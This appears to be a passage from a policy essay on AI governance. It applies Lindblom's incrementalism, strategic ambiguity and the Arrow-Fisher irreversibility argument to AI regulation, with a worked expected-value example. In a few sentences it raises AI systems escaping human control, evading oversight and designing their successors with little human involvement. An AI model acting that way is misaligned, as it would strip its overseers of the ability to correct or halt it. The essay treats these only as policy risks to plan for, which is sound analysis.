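In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials rarely rank their goals and then search for the best way to achieve them, and that they would often do worse if they tried. Instead, he said, they compare a few small changes to current policy, try one and adjust based on the results.

Lindblom pointed out that people can agree on a policy without agreeing on its purpose. In his example, liberals in Congress supported expanding old-age insurance to strengthen the welfare state, while conservatives hoped it would reduce unions' demands for private pensions. If Congress had insisted on agreeing on a goal first, it might not have passed the expansion.

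The June order may have had the same advantage, because it doesn't rank innovation and security, so supporters of either could accept it. Trump, who had called off the signing of an earlier draft, might never have signed an order that put security first. The AI Act similarly combines a single market with the protection of rights, which helped it win votes from people who cared mainly about one of them.

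In 1984, the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg made the related argument that organisations can use ambiguity deliberately, because a vague statement lets people with different views work together and makes it easier to change course. That flexibility is useful for governing a technology that changes every few months. A government that set a precise goal in 2023 might have tied it to training compute, which turned out to be a weaker guide to capability than it seemed then.

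Other research is less encouraging. Young Han Chun and Hal Rainey reported in 2005 that US federal agencies with vaguer targets and priorities tended to get lower ratings from their employees for productivity and work quality. This is only a correlation, and agencies with difficult jobs may have both vague goals and poor ratings. Richard Matland argued in 1995 that when a policy is both vague and controversial, the result depends mainly on which group controls it locally. American AI policy fits his description fairly well. For instance, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department made opposite complaints about Anthropic's safeguards, and both could claim to be protecting national security.

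### When officials can't undo a mistake

Lindblom argued that officials who move in small steps avoid serious lasting mistakes because they can correct a bad step fairly quickly. Yehezkel Dror replied in 1964 that this works only when present policies are broadly satisfactory, the problems stay much the same, and so do the means of dealing with them. Frontier AI fails the last two conditions. For example, UK AISI's Zero Energy test was already too easy for new models when the institute first used it.

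The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 why irreversible harm changes the calculation. They were writing about building on wild land, but their argument also applies to AI. Imagine that a government can allow a risky new use of AI now or wait a year to learn whether it is safe. There is a 90% chance of a benefit worth 10 and a 10% chance of a disaster. Waiting costs 3. If the government can repair the damage at a cost of 20, the expected results (with invented figures) are:

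Allow it now: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

Wait and learn: 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6

It should go ahead. But if nobody can repair the damage and the loss is 200, going ahead gives:

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11

Now the government should wait, even though the chance of a disaster is the same. Waiting is worthwhile only because officials learn something from it. If they know no more after a year, they face the same choice and have lost 3.

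Many AI policies are easy to reverse. Legislators can shorten a reporting deadline, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 within three weeks of its withdrawal. Lindblom's advice is sound for such measures, and governments lose little by trying different approaches. But published model weights and exported chips are nearly impossible to get back. If an AI system escaped human control, there might be no second attempt, though experts disagree about how likely that is. Vague goals are therefore most dangerous for the few decisions that later officials can't reverse.

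Muddling through also needs feedback, so a government that learns this way has a strong reason to publish its mistakes. Lindblom's account depends on many groups watching a policy and complaining when it harms their interests. Outsiders can't do this for the American review scheme, because the government publishes neither the scheme's rules nor its findings. European officials receive more information, but the public sees only summaries.

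### Is there an aim for AI beyond human ability?

In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 other researchers warned that governments had barely addressed autonomous AI systems and lacked the institutions to prevent recklessness. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that countries need a strategy for superintelligence, as they once did for nuclear weapons, and warned that a country racing to dominate others with it could provoke rivals to sabotage its projects. If they are right, the American goal of dominance could make the United States less safe as AI improves.

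Some politicians agree that governments are unprepared. Zac Goldsmith, a former British environment minister, said in December 2025 that governments were far behind the companies. He was one of more than 100 British parliamentarians who supported binding rules for the most powerful systems. In the United States, Representative Lori Trahan criticised the Super Intelligence Force for lacking a durable strategy authorised by Congress, according to Hindustan Times.

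In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI at least as capable as people at every mental task. This goal was much clearer than anything in the Action Plan, but it was about being first to have such a system and left open how people would control it afterwards.

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, took the opposite view in August 2025. He argued that predictions of a rapid leap to superintelligence had proved wrong and that several companies' models were improving at similar rates, so no single one would take over. Eight months later, Anthropic announced Mythos, whose hacking abilities led the administration to create a review scheme. The competition Sacks described has continued, but it hasn't removed the need for oversight.

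European officials have been more willing to predict human-level AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said in May 2025 that AI would probably approach human reasoning the following year. In November dozens of researchers asked her to retract the claim, after the Commission had disclosed that it relied on statements by the heads of AI companies. Their objection is a good reason not to build a strategy around a date supplied by the industry, but officials can still plan without knowing the date, as they do for pandemics.

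Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, would make reducing uncertainty a policy goal and would prefer measures that help in many possible futures. Governments might also reply that they already aim to keep people in control. At the Seoul summit, ministers recognised the danger of models that evade oversight, and Xi Jinping repeated the general principle in November. "Human control" is vague enough for almost everyone to support, which helps in diplomacy, but it gives an official little guidance if a company reports that its models are designing their successors with hardly any human involvement.

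Governments could prepare for that case without agreeing on an ideal future, by deciding in advance who must be told, who may halt the work and what evidence would allow it to resume. A sceptic such as Kapoor would lose little by accepting this, because officials would never need to use the instructions if AI never gets that far.
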